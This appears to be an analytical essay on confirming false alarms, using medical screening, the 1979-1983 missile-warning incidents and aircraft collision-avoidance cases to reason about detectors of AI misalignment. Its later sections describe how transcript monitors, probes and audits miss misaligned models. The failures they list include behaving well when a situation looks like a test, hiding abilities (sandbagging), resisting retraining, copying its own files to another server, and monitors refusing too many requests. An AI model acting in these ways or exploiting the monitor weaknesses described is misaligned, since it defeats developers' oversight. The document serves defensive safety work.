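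Such a detector is harder to train and test. According to the paper, the number of labelled catastrophic examples needed to certify a very low miss rate grows in proportion to L. A well-run system produces few of these examples because it prevents catastrophes, so they have to come from history, simulations or the failures of other systems. There has been no confirmed misalignment catastrophe so far, and model organisms are the nearest thing to a simulation of one.

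## Confirming an alarm before acting on it

An alarm that is usually false can still be useful if it leads to another test before anyone acts on it. Clinics give everyone a cheap screening test, with a threshold low enough to catch most people who are ill, and follow up positive results with a slower or more expensive confirmatory test. Missile-warning officers also compare satellite data with radar data to confirm an alarm. How much the confirmatory test helps depends on its accuracy and on whether it is wrong in the same cases as the screening test.

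### The arithmetic of two tests

If 100 of 100,000 cases are dangerous, a screening test with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate flags 1,089 cases. A confirmatory test with the same overall error rates then checks the flagged cases, and someone acts only if the result is positive again.

| | Dangerous cases flagged | Harmless cases flagged | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
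| Screening test alone | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| Plus an independent confirmatory test | 81 | 10 | 89% |
| Plus a confirmatory test that repeats 30% of the false alarms and 95% of the true ones | 86 | 300 | 22% |

Independence here means that harmless cases that fooled the screening test are no more likely than other harmless cases to fool the confirmatory test, and likewise for the dangerous cases that it caught. Each positive result then multiplies the odds by 90:

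1/999 × 90 × 90 = 8.1, or 89%

In the last row, the confirmatory test's likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.30, or about 3.2, because it has to separate cases that already look alike to the screening test:

1/999 × 90 × 3.2 = 0.29, or 22%

Multiplying by a likelihood ratio based on the confirmatory test's published error rates gives 89% in both situations. The correct likelihood ratio uses only the flagged cases, and is the share of true alarms that the confirmatory test repeats divided by the share of false alarms that it repeats.

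A small correlation is enough to do most of the damage. If both tests have a false-positive rate of f, and their false alarms have a correlation of r, the confirmatory test repeats a share f + r(1 − f) of the false alarms. With f at 1%, and a confirmatory test that catches 90% of the true alarms, the results are:

| Correlation between false alarms | False alarms repeated | Share of confirmed alarms that are true |
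|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 89% |
| 0.01 | 2% | 80% |
| 0.05 | 6% | 58% |
| 0.1 | 11% | 43% |
| 0.3 | 31% | 21% |

More tests of the same kind don't solve this. If 3 in every 1,000 harmless cases have a feature that sets off every test of that kind, adding more of those tests won't rule them out. Even if the tests never missed a dangerous case, at most 25% of the confirmed alarms would be true.

Requiring two positive results also means missing more dangerous cases. The independent pair finds 81 of the 100, and no confirmatory test can recover the ten that the screening test missed. This is the usual argument for a lenient screening test, and it holds only if the confirmatory test is the better of the two. Suppose the screening threshold is lowered along the same ROC curve until the test flags 10% of harmless cases and 99% of dangerous ones. If the confirmatory test has a sensitivity of 98%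 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the change raises the number of dangerous cases the pair finds from 88 to 97. It also raises false alarms from one to ten and requires 9,000 more confirmatory tests. If the confirmatory test is no better than the screening test, keeping false alarms down to ten means making the confirmatory test so strict that it catches only 70% of the dangerous cases that reach it, and the pair finds 69 instead of 81.

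If the two tests are independent, a negative result on the second multiplies the odds by 0.1/0.99, which lowers the probability from 8% to 0.9%. That is still nine times the probability before either test.

### Confirmatory tests in medicine

Even after two positive tests, a diagnosis can still be more likely wrong than right, as HIV testing in American workplaces around 1990 shows. Swets and colleagues report an estimate that about 3 in 1,000 employees were infected. An employee who tested positive on both the best screening test and the best confirmatory test had only a 13% chance of having HIV. Together, the two results multiplied the odds of infection by only about 50, whereas a single test with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate would multiply them by 90. Laboratories have since adopted much more accurate tests, so the 13% figure no longer applies.

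The screening tests' thresholds came partly from their earlier use on donated blood, where a false alarm wastes a pint of blood. Manufacturers kept those thresholds when doctors began using the tests to diagnose people. The thresholds also differed widely. One approved test had a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 17%, and another 92% and 5%. In a workforce of 100,000 with 300 infections, the more lenient test would find nine more infections and send about 12,000 more uninfected people for a confirmatory test. Whether that is reasonable depends on how good and cheap the confirmatory test is, but Swets and colleagues found no published rationale for any of the thresholds.

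Prostate screening has gained a different kind of confirmatory test, a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan between the blood test and the biopsy. The blood test measures prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein whose level rises with cancer but also with harmless enlargement or inflammation of the prostate. Doctors traditionally followed a high reading with a biopsy that took samples from all over the gland, and these biopsies often found small, slow cancers that would never have harmed the man. The MRI scan looks for a visible tumour, which inflammation and enlargement often don't resemble.

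The Swedish trial GÖTEBORG-2 tested this sequence on about 18,000 men aged 50 to 60. In the comparison group, men with a high PSA had the full set of samples taken whatever the scan showed. In the other group, only men with a suspicious scan had a biopsy, and only of the suspicious area. The first results, published in 2022, were:

| | Full biopsy after a high PSA | Biopsy only after a suspicious scan |
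|---|---|---|
| Men found to have a clinically insignificant cancer | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Men found to have a clinically significant cancer | 1.1% | 0.9% |

With the scan, doctors found half as many cancers that the men would have been better off not knowing about. The scan may also have missed some cancers that mattered, since the difference in the bottom row could be real or due to chance. After about four years of repeated screening, doctors had found 15 advanced or high-risk cancers in the group with the scan and 23 in a comparison group of the same size. This is reassuring, because missed cancers would have had time to grow, but the numbers are too small to settle the question.

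Breast screening programmes in Britain and much of Europe have two readers examine each mammogram, and a third reader or a panel settles disagreements. The rule for combining the readers' judgments matters as much as the number of readers. If each reader has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%, and they err independently, recalling a woman when either is suspicious raises sensitivity to 96% and the false-positive rate to 9.75%. Recalling her only when both are suspicious lowers them to 64% and 0.25%. In practice, readers gain less from either rule because they look at the same image and so tend to make some of the same errors. A second reader can correct a lapse of attention, but can't see a tumour that dense tissue hides. Ultrasound can sometimes reveal such a tumour, which is why clinics don't rely only on more readers to confirm a suspicious mammogram.

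Another Swedish trial, MASAI, tested whether every mammogram needs two readers. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary double reading or to a procedure in which an AI system first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Two radiologists then read the mammograms with the highest score and one read the rest, and they could all see the AI's score and markings. The AI procedure reduced the number of readings by 44%. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and the false-positive rates were nearly the same, at 1.5% and 1.4%.

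Finding more cancers isn't necessarily an improvement, because some of the extra ones may be overdiagnosed. The trial therefore also counted interval cancers, which appear between screenings and include those that screening missed. Results published in 2026 showed 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. That difference could be chance, but the trial was designed only to show that the AI procedure was not appreciably worse, and it did show that. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it. The procedure uses the second reader where a second opinion is most likely to change the decision. But a radiologist who has seen the AI's score isn't an independent check on it, so the trial measures how well the two work together and doesn't justify multiplying the likelihood ratios of the AI and the radiologist.

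### Sensors that detect different things

American warning satellites detect the heat of a rocket motor, while the radars detect the echo from the missile itself. Engineers call this use of two different physical effects dual phenomenology. Hart and Goldwater call it only a cross-check for evaluating ambiguous data, though people often describe it as a rule that both kinds of sensor must agree before anyone responds. Russia may require more than a cross-check. According to an analysis that Chatham House cites, radars must verify a signal of missile attack before the President and the military leadership decide whether to retaliate.

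Infrared satellites and radars have different natural causes of false alarms. Reflected sunlight set off a Soviet satellite alarm in 1983, but it produces no radar echo. The moon does produce one, which caused a false report of an attack at a radar station in Greenland in 1960 (National Security Archive, *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, 2012). However, the moon's infrared signal doesn't resemble a rocket motor's. So when both sensors report a launch, multiplying their likelihood ratios gives nearly the right combined ratio. But waiting for the radars could use up nearly half of the warning time. By the National Security Archive's figures, satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes of warning of an attack with intercontinental missiles, and the older radars gave about 15.

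On 9 November 1979, the displays at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that assesses missile warnings, showed a massive Soviet attack. The same picture appeared at the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers, and at the Pentagon. The officer in charge at the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior commanders.

Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, passed on Defense Secretary Harold Brown's written explanation for President Carter. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but within a minute, officers at the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed that their direct sensor data didn't match it. The satellites were working normally and had detected no launches, and the radars had detected nothing either. Brown wrote that the officers conclusively judged the attack false in less than six minutes.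 The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives the time as eight minutes.

In that time NORAD had launched ten fighters, and the President's emergency command aircraft had taken off without him. Brown assured Carter that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert. But *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes missile crews under the Great Plains who received the warning and strapped themselves into their chairs, ready to launch.

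The false attack came from test data, usually said to be a training tape that someone loaded by mistake. But NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that investigators still could not reproduce the failure after months of tests. He left open whether a person, the computer or both had caused it.

The sensors' silence was strong evidence against an attack because they would almost certainly have detected a real one of that size. If the satellites and the radars would each miss 1 in 100 such attacks, independently of each other, silence from both divides the odds of an attack by about 10,000. An officer who had thought the display 50% likely to be right should then put the chance of an attack at about 0.01%.

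The alarms of June 1980 began with a faulty chip in the equipment that sent NORAD's warnings to other command posts. NORAD continuously sent a test message in the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown's memo to Carter, and a NORAD talking paper, Budura's *3/6 June False Indications* (1980), make it possible to reconstruct the alarm of 3 June:

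| Minutes after the first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Strategic Air Command's display shows 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 |
| 2 | The command sends bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 6 | Its display shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
| 14 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a missile display conference |
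| 24 | The officer raises it to a threat assessment conference |
| 26 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 32 | The conference ends |
| 33 | The Strategic Air Command ends its alert |

Hart and Goldwater report that every command post realised within minutes that the data were false. The sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different command posts had different numbers. That last difference was partly luck. If the chip had put the same number into every message, the Pentagon and the Strategic Air Command could have compared their displays and found that they agreed, but only because both contained the same error. NORAD's own display never showed the false missiles, because it received its data by another route. At the time, NORAD had no way to see what it was sending to everyone else.

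The confirmation procedure also had side effects. According to Hart and Goldwater, the duty officer called the threat assessment conference to end the incident by making sure everyone knew there was no threat. But calling one automatically started preparations for war, so an aircraft took off in response to an alarm that nobody believed. Hart and Goldwater say it took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, while in Budura's timetable it took off a few minutes before the formal assessment. On either account, the officers could not ask for a senior opinion without also triggering part of the response.

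Three days later, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration as on 3 June to reproduce the fault, and it recurred. A software change intended to catch the error didn't work, and false missiles appeared on the displays of several command posts. NORAD's officers rejected the data almost at once, and the missile display conference ended about four minutes after the first false display. The Strategic Air Command had nevertheless again sent its crews to start their engines, and its alert lasted until 17 minutes after that display. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, attributes the June alarms to the faulty component and to insufficient checks on outgoing messages, and the 1979 alarm to test data in the live system, so better sensors would not have prevented these alarms.

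A different problem arose on 15 March 1980, when the Soviet Union launched four missiles from near the Kuril Islands to train its troops. The officers worried about where one of them might land. Odom (1980) writes in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the missile's possible paths took in Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The missiles were real, so any number of satellites and radars could have confirmed them, but confirming that a missile exists doesn't show where it is going or why.

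### The Norwegian rocket

The same was true on 25 January 1995, when scientists launched a four-stage rocket from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. It was larger than Norway's earlier rockets. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear War and the Science Experiment of January 25, 1995* describes two coincidences that made it look dangerous. A computer in the Russian warning system matched the rocket's radar data to an American Trident missile, partly because the rocket released its nose cone at about the height and speed expected of one. The rocket's path could also have carried a warhead to a point where an explosion would blind Russian radars before a larger attack.

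Chatham House reports that the Russian satellites were working properly. They covered the missile fields in the United States, so they could show that no larger attack had begun there, but they could hardly identify a single rocket off Norway. Officers could identify it by tracking it for a few more minutes. They concluded that it was heading away from Russia and stood down.

The Norwegian foreign ministry had also provided evidence that did not depend on sensors, in a letter sent to neighbouring countries on 21 December 1994. The letter gave the launch site, the expected impact areas and a launch period from 15 January to 10 February. Accounts differ on what happened to it in Moscow, but the radar operators apparently did not have the information and so could not use it to check the alarm.

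Experts disagree about how dangerous the incident was. PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch* says that the details were never officially disclosed, but concludes that the alarm seems to have reached the top of the chain of command. President Yeltsin said that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) quotes a former CIA official who called it the most dangerous moment of the missile age. It also quotes the Russian nuclear expert Pavel Podvig, who thinks it very unlikely that the alarm reached Yeltsin. Podvig finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene a day later, and rates the incident's seriousness 3 out of 10. He adds that the Russian system was not designed to launch in response to a single missile, and that the standard procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on Russian territory. If he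 is right, the main protection was a very strict threshold for launching, which would have prevented a launch even if the officers had misidentified the rocket for longer.

AI developers can set off their own alarms when they stage misbehaviour to test a model. For example, a team that tests whether an agent will copy its own files to another server produces transcripts that a monitor should flag. In 1979, NORAD took several minutes to establish that an attack on its screens was a test. The people who handle an AI developer's alarms can dismiss a flag in seconds if the team registered the test in advance and they can search the register immediately. They still have to check that the flagged behaviour is what the test was meant to provoke.

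### Pairs of misalignment detectors

A transcript monitor, a probe and an audit use different evidence, and so does a retraining test, in which developers train a model further to see whether a hidden behaviour or ability comes out. For example, if they suspect that a model is failing maths questions on purpose, they can train it briefly on correct answers. A model that really lacks the ability should improve slowly, while one that was hiding it may improve almost at once. Each detector has typical reasons for failing:

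| Detector | Evidence | Why it may raise a false alarm | Why it may miss a misaligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript monitor | What the model writes and does | A legitimate step looks like sabotage | The text contains no sign of deception |
| Probe | Internal activations | An unfamiliar model or topic shifts the scores | The lie differs internally from the lies in the training data |
| Audit of behaviour | Responses to staged situations | The model thinks the testers want it to obey a bad instruction | The model recognises the test and behaves well |
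| Retraining test | Changes after further training | The training teaches the behaviour instead of revealing it | The model resists the training |

A second transcript monitor is a poor check on the first, even if a different company built it, because both read the same text. If an agent edits a firewall's settings for a good reason that doesn't appear in the transcript, both may flag it. A monitor and an audit of behaviour have different false alarms, but both depend on the model doing something visibly wrong, so a model that behaves well whenever a situation looks like a test could get past both. In one of the comparisons by Hollinsworth and colleagues, the monitor and the agent used the same underlying model. This is easy to set up, but if the agent is misaligned, the monitor may be too.

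A probe and a transcript monitor are a more promising combination, because a probe can sometimes tell a lie from an honest denial in the same words, which a monitor that sees only the text cannot do. But the probe's reliability can depend on the question used with it. To check each step, Hollinsworth and colleagues added a question about the agent's conduct, filled in the answer themselves and ran the probe on the result. In the long BashArena tasks, general questions, such as whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for, led to false alarms, so they asked specifically about a hidden side task. A developer who doesn't know what form the misbehaviour will take may not be able to ask such a specific question.

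The evidence that such combinations help is mixed. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite several studies in which probes did at least as well as text monitors. They also cite one by Sheshadri and colleagues in which an AI agent that audited models did no better when it had access to the models' internals. In the FIBS study, the best probe and a direct question to the model did well on partly different organisms, which suggests that their misses are at least partly independent. This result is not evidence about their false alarms, which matter more for confirmation when misalignment is rare.

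Detectors can also share errors that come from their training or testing. Hollinsworth and colleagues used language models to filter the transcripts on which they trained their probes, to estimate how many labels were wrong, and to label the agents' steps in the tests. If a language model used as a monitor has the same misconception as one that produced the labels, the monitor's errors will be counted as correct. A probe trained on those labels may learn the misconception too. The monitor and the probe would then agree because they share a misconception, whatever the suspected model had done, just as two command posts would agree if they received the same faulty message.

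A developer can measure the most important part of this dependence fairly easily by running the screening detector on many transcripts that it has good reason to consider harmless, then running the confirmatory detector on the false alarms. With a false-positive rate of 1%, 10,000 harmless transcripts produce about 100 false alarms. If the confirmatory detector repeats 30 of them, the true share it repeats is probably between 21% and 40%. If it repeats only one, the true share could still be about 5%. In the earlier example, a share of 5% instead of 1% reduces the proportion of confirmed alarms that are correct from 89% to 62%. Small test sets are nearly useless for this measurement. The smallest set of honest answers for a model organism in the FIBS study allows only four false alarms at a rate of 2%. Even if a confirmatory detector repeated 30% of such alarms, it would repeat none of the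 four almost a quarter of the time.

The other half of the likelihood ratio, the share of true alarms that the confirmatory detector repeats, has to come from model organisms, and here the sensors of the missile-warning system are a misleading guide. Their silence refuted the alarms of 1979 and 1980 because they would almost certainly have detected a mass attack. The best probe in the FIBS study caught a median of 40% of the organisms' lies about their goals, at a false-positive rate of at most 2%. If it stays silent, it multiplies the odds by

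0.60 / 0.98 = 0.61

The model with 20 flagged transcripts had a 33% chance of being misaligned, given a prior of 1%. If this probe finds nothing when the model denies having a hidden goal, the probability drops only to 23%. If the probe flags the denial, the likelihood ratio of 20 raises the probability to 91%, provided that the probe's errors are independent of the monitor's. A rule that requires both detectors to flag the model would therefore treat a 23% chance of misalignment as an all-clear. With detectors this insensitive, a developer should combine the likelihood ratios and compare the resulting probability with the threshold for each action, instead of letting a negative probe result cancel the alarm.

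Cost also affects which detector should come first. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that text monitors can cost orders of magnitude more to run than probes, so it makes sense to run a probe on every step and a monitor only on the steps it flags. If the probe flags 1.1% of steps, the monitor's costs fall by a factor of about 90. The monitor may also fail to answer. Hollinsworth and colleagues left commercial monitors such as Opus 5.5 out of one comparison because the monitors blocked too many of the requests. An escalation procedure has to specify what happens when a monitor refuses, and it should not treat the refusal as a negative result.

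Anthropic described a two-stage system of this kind in 2026, for users who try to trick a model into giving dangerous help. Lightweight classifiers check all the traffic and pass suspicious exchanges to a classifier that needs more computing power. The first stage can have a low threshold because its flags lead only to another check. Anthropic reported that the system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic and needed about one fortieth of the computing power of its single-stage predecessor. Misalignment may be harder to detect, since a model's goals, unlike users' requests, are not visible in the text. If a misaligned behaviour occurs once in 10,000 exchanges, only 15% of alarms would be true even with 90% sensitivity and a false-positive rate of 0.05%. Such a system can reasonably block an exchange by itself, but people considering a larger step, such as withdrawing the model, need further evidence.

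### What to do while waiting

A confirmatory test can take anything from seconds for a second monitor to weeks for an audit. Meanwhile, the developer can leave the model in use, restrict it or withdraw it. The Strategic Air Command faced the same choice with less time. According to Brown's memo, it sent crews to their aircraft even when it knew the data were ambiguous. Starting the engines gave the bombers a chance to escape if the warning was real, without committing anyone to an attack, and the crews could switch the engines off if it was false.

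A two-day restriction does little damage, but it also prevents only two days' worth of harm, so a temporary restriction isn't always justified. In the earlier illustration, restricting a harmless model caused a loss of 100 and restricting a misaligned one prevented a loss of 1,000, so the developer should act if the probability of misalignment is above 9%. If a shorter restriction reduces both numbers in proportion, the threshold is still 9%, and a single alarm with an 8% chance of being true doesn't reach it.

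The threshold drops if the restriction removes much of the danger and little of the usefulness. Suppose an agent can go on reading files and writing code but can't send money, delete backups or change its own monitoring without approval. If this costs a tenth as much as the full restriction and prevents nine tenths of the harm, the developer should impose it when the probability of misalignment is above

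10 / (10 + 900) = 1.1%

An alarm with an 8% chance of being true easily justifies an interim restriction. If an independent confirmatory test is then negative, the probability falls to 0.9% and the developer can lift the restriction. If the test is positive, the probability rises to 89% and much stronger measures are justified. An interim restriction is also easier to justify if the harm is likely to come early, as when an agent is about to make an irreversible change.

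Precautions can do harm that the people taking them don't see. After the 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that such errors were "fraught with a tremendous danger". The National Security Archive recounts that in 1980 journalists asked whether Soviet officers might see American forces going on alert and respond in kind, and that a defense official could not promise they wouldn't. Either side could have mistaken the other's precautions for evidence of an attack. An AI model may likewise notice that it has lost access to some of its tools. If it is misaligned, it may infer that it is under suspicion and behave well until the restriction ends, which would spoil an audit of its behaviour.

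Developers can reduce this problem by copying the model, an option doctors and officers don't have. They can save its weights, its logs and the full context of the flagged transcript before they restrict it, then run the confirmatory tests on the copy. This preserves the conditions that led to the alarm, protects the evidence from an agent that might alter it, and keeps the tests away from real users and accounts. On 6 June 1980 NORAD searched for a fault on its live system, which sent crews running to their bombers. Running the same prompt through the copy many times shows how often the behaviour occurs, but it isn't independent confirmation, because a monitor that was wrong about the situation the first time will probably be wrong again.

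## Deciding what the human reviewer may do

A person may still be able to overrule an alarm after any confirmatory tests are complete. The older fields give that person very different amounts of freedom. In 1983 a Soviet officer rejected a missile warning that his computer had given its highest reliability rating. A pilot must obey a resolution advisory even if an air traffic controller has just ordered the opposite.

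### The false alarm of 26 September 1983

Soviet ground radars could detect warheads only after they rose above the horizon, which left about 15 minutes for a decision. Forden and colleagues explain that the Soviet Union added satellites, called Oko ("eye"), to extend this to perhaps 30 minutes. American satellites look down on the whole surface of the Earth, but the Oko satellites watched its edge, where a rising missile would stand out against black space. Forden adds in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that light reflected from clouds or snow at such a shallow angle passes through a lot of air, which makes false alarms less likely.

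The satellites had been in service for about a year when Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov took charge of their control centre near Moscow on the night of 25 September 1983. He was an engineer who had written the instructions for the technical staff, and he was standing in for a colleague. Relations with the United States were very tense. Three weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter pilot had shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board.

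Shortly after midnight a siren sounded and a screen displayed the word "launch". Petrov recalled in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) that the computer gave the alert its highest reliability rating. The system then reported four more launches, and the alert changed to "missile strike". He told Libak (2004), a Danish journalist, that he and his staff had 8 to 10 minutes to judge whether the alarm was false. The duty officer at the next level of command had automatically received the same alert, and told him by telephone to take it easy and do his job. Petrov then reported a false alarm. Twenty-three minutes later nothing had happened, and he knew he had been right. In both interviews he describes calling his superiors, though some accounts say he kept the alert from them.

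Petrov gave several reasons for his doubts. He had learned to expect a massive American first strike, and five missiles could do little damage. He knew the satellite system was new and unrefined, and Chatham House reports that he had spent several weeks debugging its main computer. Even the high reliability rating made him suspicious, because a target had to pass 28 or 29 checks to earn it, and he doubted any could in that night's conditions. His staff saw no missile trail on their monitors, and radar operators had detected nothing.

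Real missiles would have stayed below the radars' horizon for roughly the first 15 minutes, so the radars' failure to detect anything in that time was not evidence for or against an attack (its likelihood ratio was 1). The missing trail may not have meant much either, since Chatham House says poor weather prevented a visual check. Petrov described the decision as more gut feeling than logic, according to WGBH's *The Unsung Soviet Officer Who Averted Nuclear War* (2017), and later put the odds at 50-50.

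Sunlight probably caused the alarm. Forden and colleagues calculated that the satellite, the American missile fields and the sun were in line at the moment of the alarm. High clouds over Montana could then have acted as mirrors and sent far more light towards the satellite than its designers had allowed for. As more clouds caught the light, the computer reported more launches. The following year, the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite to view the same missile fields from a different angle, so that sunlight could not cause false alarms from both at once.

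### Whether a confirmed alarm would have led to war

Many accounts credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. The BBC describes retaliation as almost certain in the political climate of 1983. Blair (2014), an American expert on nuclear command, writes that the Soviet Union had followed the United States in adopting launch on warning, which allows leaders to fire before any enemy warhead has landed.

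Chatham House disagrees about the policy, saying that the Soviet Union is believed to have planned to launch under attack, which means firing its surviving missiles after the first ones had been hit. This fits Podvig's description of Russian procedure in 1995, which was to wait for nuclear explosions on the country's territory. If that was the policy in 1983, the worst immediate result of a confirmed alarm would have been a preliminary command, which prepares the forces to receive a launch order but doesn't launch anything.

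Petrov was also several steps away from the decision to launch. According to the journalist David Hoffman, who interviewed Petrov and is cited by Chatham House, Petrov reported to the headquarters of the warning system. The headquarters reported to the general staff, which would have consulted the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov. Each step took time, and within about 15 minutes the radars should have detected any real missiles.

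On this evidence, confirming the alarm would probably not have led to a nuclear launch, but it could have. Frightened leaders might not have followed official policy, and a preliminary command could have alarmed the United States. Forden thinks the Soviet Union might have launched by mistake if the sunlight had produced hundreds of false missiles instead of five.

### Judging an alarm from prior knowledge

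Petrov's reasoning can be written as a calculation, though he did not make one and all the inputs here are guesses. Suppose the chance of an attack on that night was 1 in 10,000. The system had been running for about a year, so suppose that it produced a false alarm of this kind on one night in 300. If it never missed a real attack, the alarm multiplied the odds by 300 and raised the probability of an attack to 3%. Now suppose that only 1% of real first strikes would appear as about five missiles, compared with half of all false alarms. The small number of missiles then multiplied the odds by

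0.01 / 0.5 = 1/50

and reduced the probability to 0.06%. An officer who had started at 1%, because of the political crisis, would have ended at 6%. To arrive at the even odds that Petrov remembered, he would have had to start at 14%.

Petrov's knowledge that the system was immature mattered as much as the number of missiles. If the system had produced only one such false alarm in ten years, the officer who started at 1% would have ended at 42% instead of 6%. The computer's reliability rating didn't account for the system's immaturity, because the rating came from that same system. He improved the decision by adding information the alarm had not used.

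The argument from the number of missiles has a weakness, because an enemy might begin with a few missiles aimed at radars or command posts. Russian officers took a single rocket seriously in 1995 for that reason. The argument would also have made the American false alarm of 1979 more convincing, since the simulated attack that appeared on screens involved hundreds of missiles.

One good outcome can't show that human review is reliable. An officer who dismissed every warning without looking at it would have done equally well that night, and nobody knows how Petrov would have judged a real attack. Even for false alarms, one success in one attempt rules out only success rates below 5%, at the usual 95% confidence. Petrov told Libak that it was difficult to know whether his colleagues would have acted differently, but he told the BBC that they were professional soldiers trained to obey orders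 and would have raised the alarm. If what he told the BBC is right, the outcome depended on who happened to be on duty.

### Why pilots must obey

*Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* (2022) is guidance from IATA, the airlines' trade association, and EUROCONTROL, Europe's air traffic organisation. It says pilots should begin to respond to a resolution advisory within five seconds and follow it even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction. They may refuse only if obeying would endanger the aircraft, and warnings of a stall, dangerous wind or nearby ground take priority. Seeing another aircraft is not a reason to refuse, because that aircraft may not be the one that triggered the advisory.

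The rules were less clear on 1 July 2002, when a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft approached each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A single controller was working that night and noticed the danger late. The times below come from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's accident investigation agency, and from Learmount, an aviation journalist who described its findings.

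| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev's crew to descend, and they begin to do so |
| 36 | The Tupolev's crew receive an advisory to climb, and the Boeing's crew one to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report that they are descending because of an advisory |
| 8 | The Tupolev's crew receive an advisory to climb faster |
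| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's crew noticed the contradiction. In the cockpit transcript published by the BFU, one of them points out the instruction to climb and another says that the controller is guiding them down. They continued to descend, and the Boeing descended too because its crew obeyed their own advisory. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, the investigators named the controller's late reaction and the Tupolev crew's continued descent as the immediate causes. But the Tupolev crew had not broken a clear rule. Aviation Safety Network lists incomplete and partly contradictory TCAS regulations and manuals among the deeper causes.

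Requiring pilots to obey the alarm suits aviation because they usually have little information to add. TCAS measures the other aircraft's altitude and distance every second, while a pilot may see only a light in the dark. If both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units also exchange signals so that one crew climbs and the other descends. A pilot who overrules an advisory therefore undermines the other crew's maneuver as well. An unnecessary climb does little harm, so obeying many false alarms is acceptable. None of this was true for Petrov. His superiors could have done enormous harm by acting on a false alarm, and he had several minutes to assess the alarm and some knowledge that the computer's assessment did not include.

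### How often pilots obey

Pilots often don't follow the rule, at least not promptly. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (2022) examined a year of radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours. Michalski and Drozdowski selected 1,176 initial advisories that lasted at least eight seconds and checked each aircraft's vertical speed eight seconds after the advisory, then again at 12 seconds if the advisory was still in force. They could not judge compliance for about one in eight advisories because the radar messages did not include the required vertical speed.

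| Response | After 8 seconds | After 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak | 24% | 17% |
| Opposite direction | 34% | 17% |
| Excessive | 5% | 11% |

The figure of 34% does not mean that a third of pilots disobeyed. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 1,500 feet per minute when the pilot receives an advisory to descend. A pilot who meets the international standard reacts after five seconds and then changes the vertical speed by about 483 feet per minute every second. After eight seconds, the aircraft's vertical speed is

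1,500 − 3 × 483 = 51 feet per minute

The aircraft is still climbing slightly, so the strict method counts the response as opposite. The radar data also arrive only every four seconds and give imprecise vertical speeds. Michalski and Drozdowski suspect that the strict method counts too many opposite responses. They also tried a second method that allows for the pilot's reaction time, and it counted only about 5% of responses to climb and descend advisories as opposite. But under either method, pilots correctly followed no more than 33% of these advisories.

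Lack of practice may be part of the reason. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020), a shorter account of the study, gives a rate of one advisory in 6,567 flight hours, far lower than the rate around Boston. A pilot who flies 800 hours a year would receive one about every eight years. The study didn't investigate why pilots responded as they did, and could not show how many collisions their responses would cause.

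Eurocontrol had asked pilots why they did not follow advisories in an earlier survey of 3,800 pilots in 90 countries. According to *TCAS RA Survey*, pilots reported not following about 11% of advisories, far fewer than the radar study suggests. In 45% of these cases they had seen the other aircraft and decided to avoid it by eye. In another 15% the advisory ended before they could respond, and in 11% they were close to the ground. The analysts considered about 38% of the cases possibly legitimate, but not those in which pilots relied on seeing the other aircraft.

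Like Petrov, these pilots believed they had better information than the alarm. The survey page describes a 2011 incident that shows the danger of acting on that belief. A Finnair crew who had another aircraft in sight ignored an advisory to climb and continued to descend. The other crew had already obeyed their own advisory to descend, and then received a second one to climb instead. The Finnair crew's view of the traffic may have been accurate, but the other crew could not know what the Finnair crew intended to do.

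Some Airbus aircraft now fly the advised manoeuvre automatically while the pilots supervise. This removes the pilots' delay and most of their failures to follow the advice, and is reasonable because the manoeuvre is brief and easy to reverse.

### Experiments on reviewers

Human reviewers are predictably more likely to miss things that are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools among other objects on a cluttered background, much like luggage on an airport X-ray. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in 100 did.

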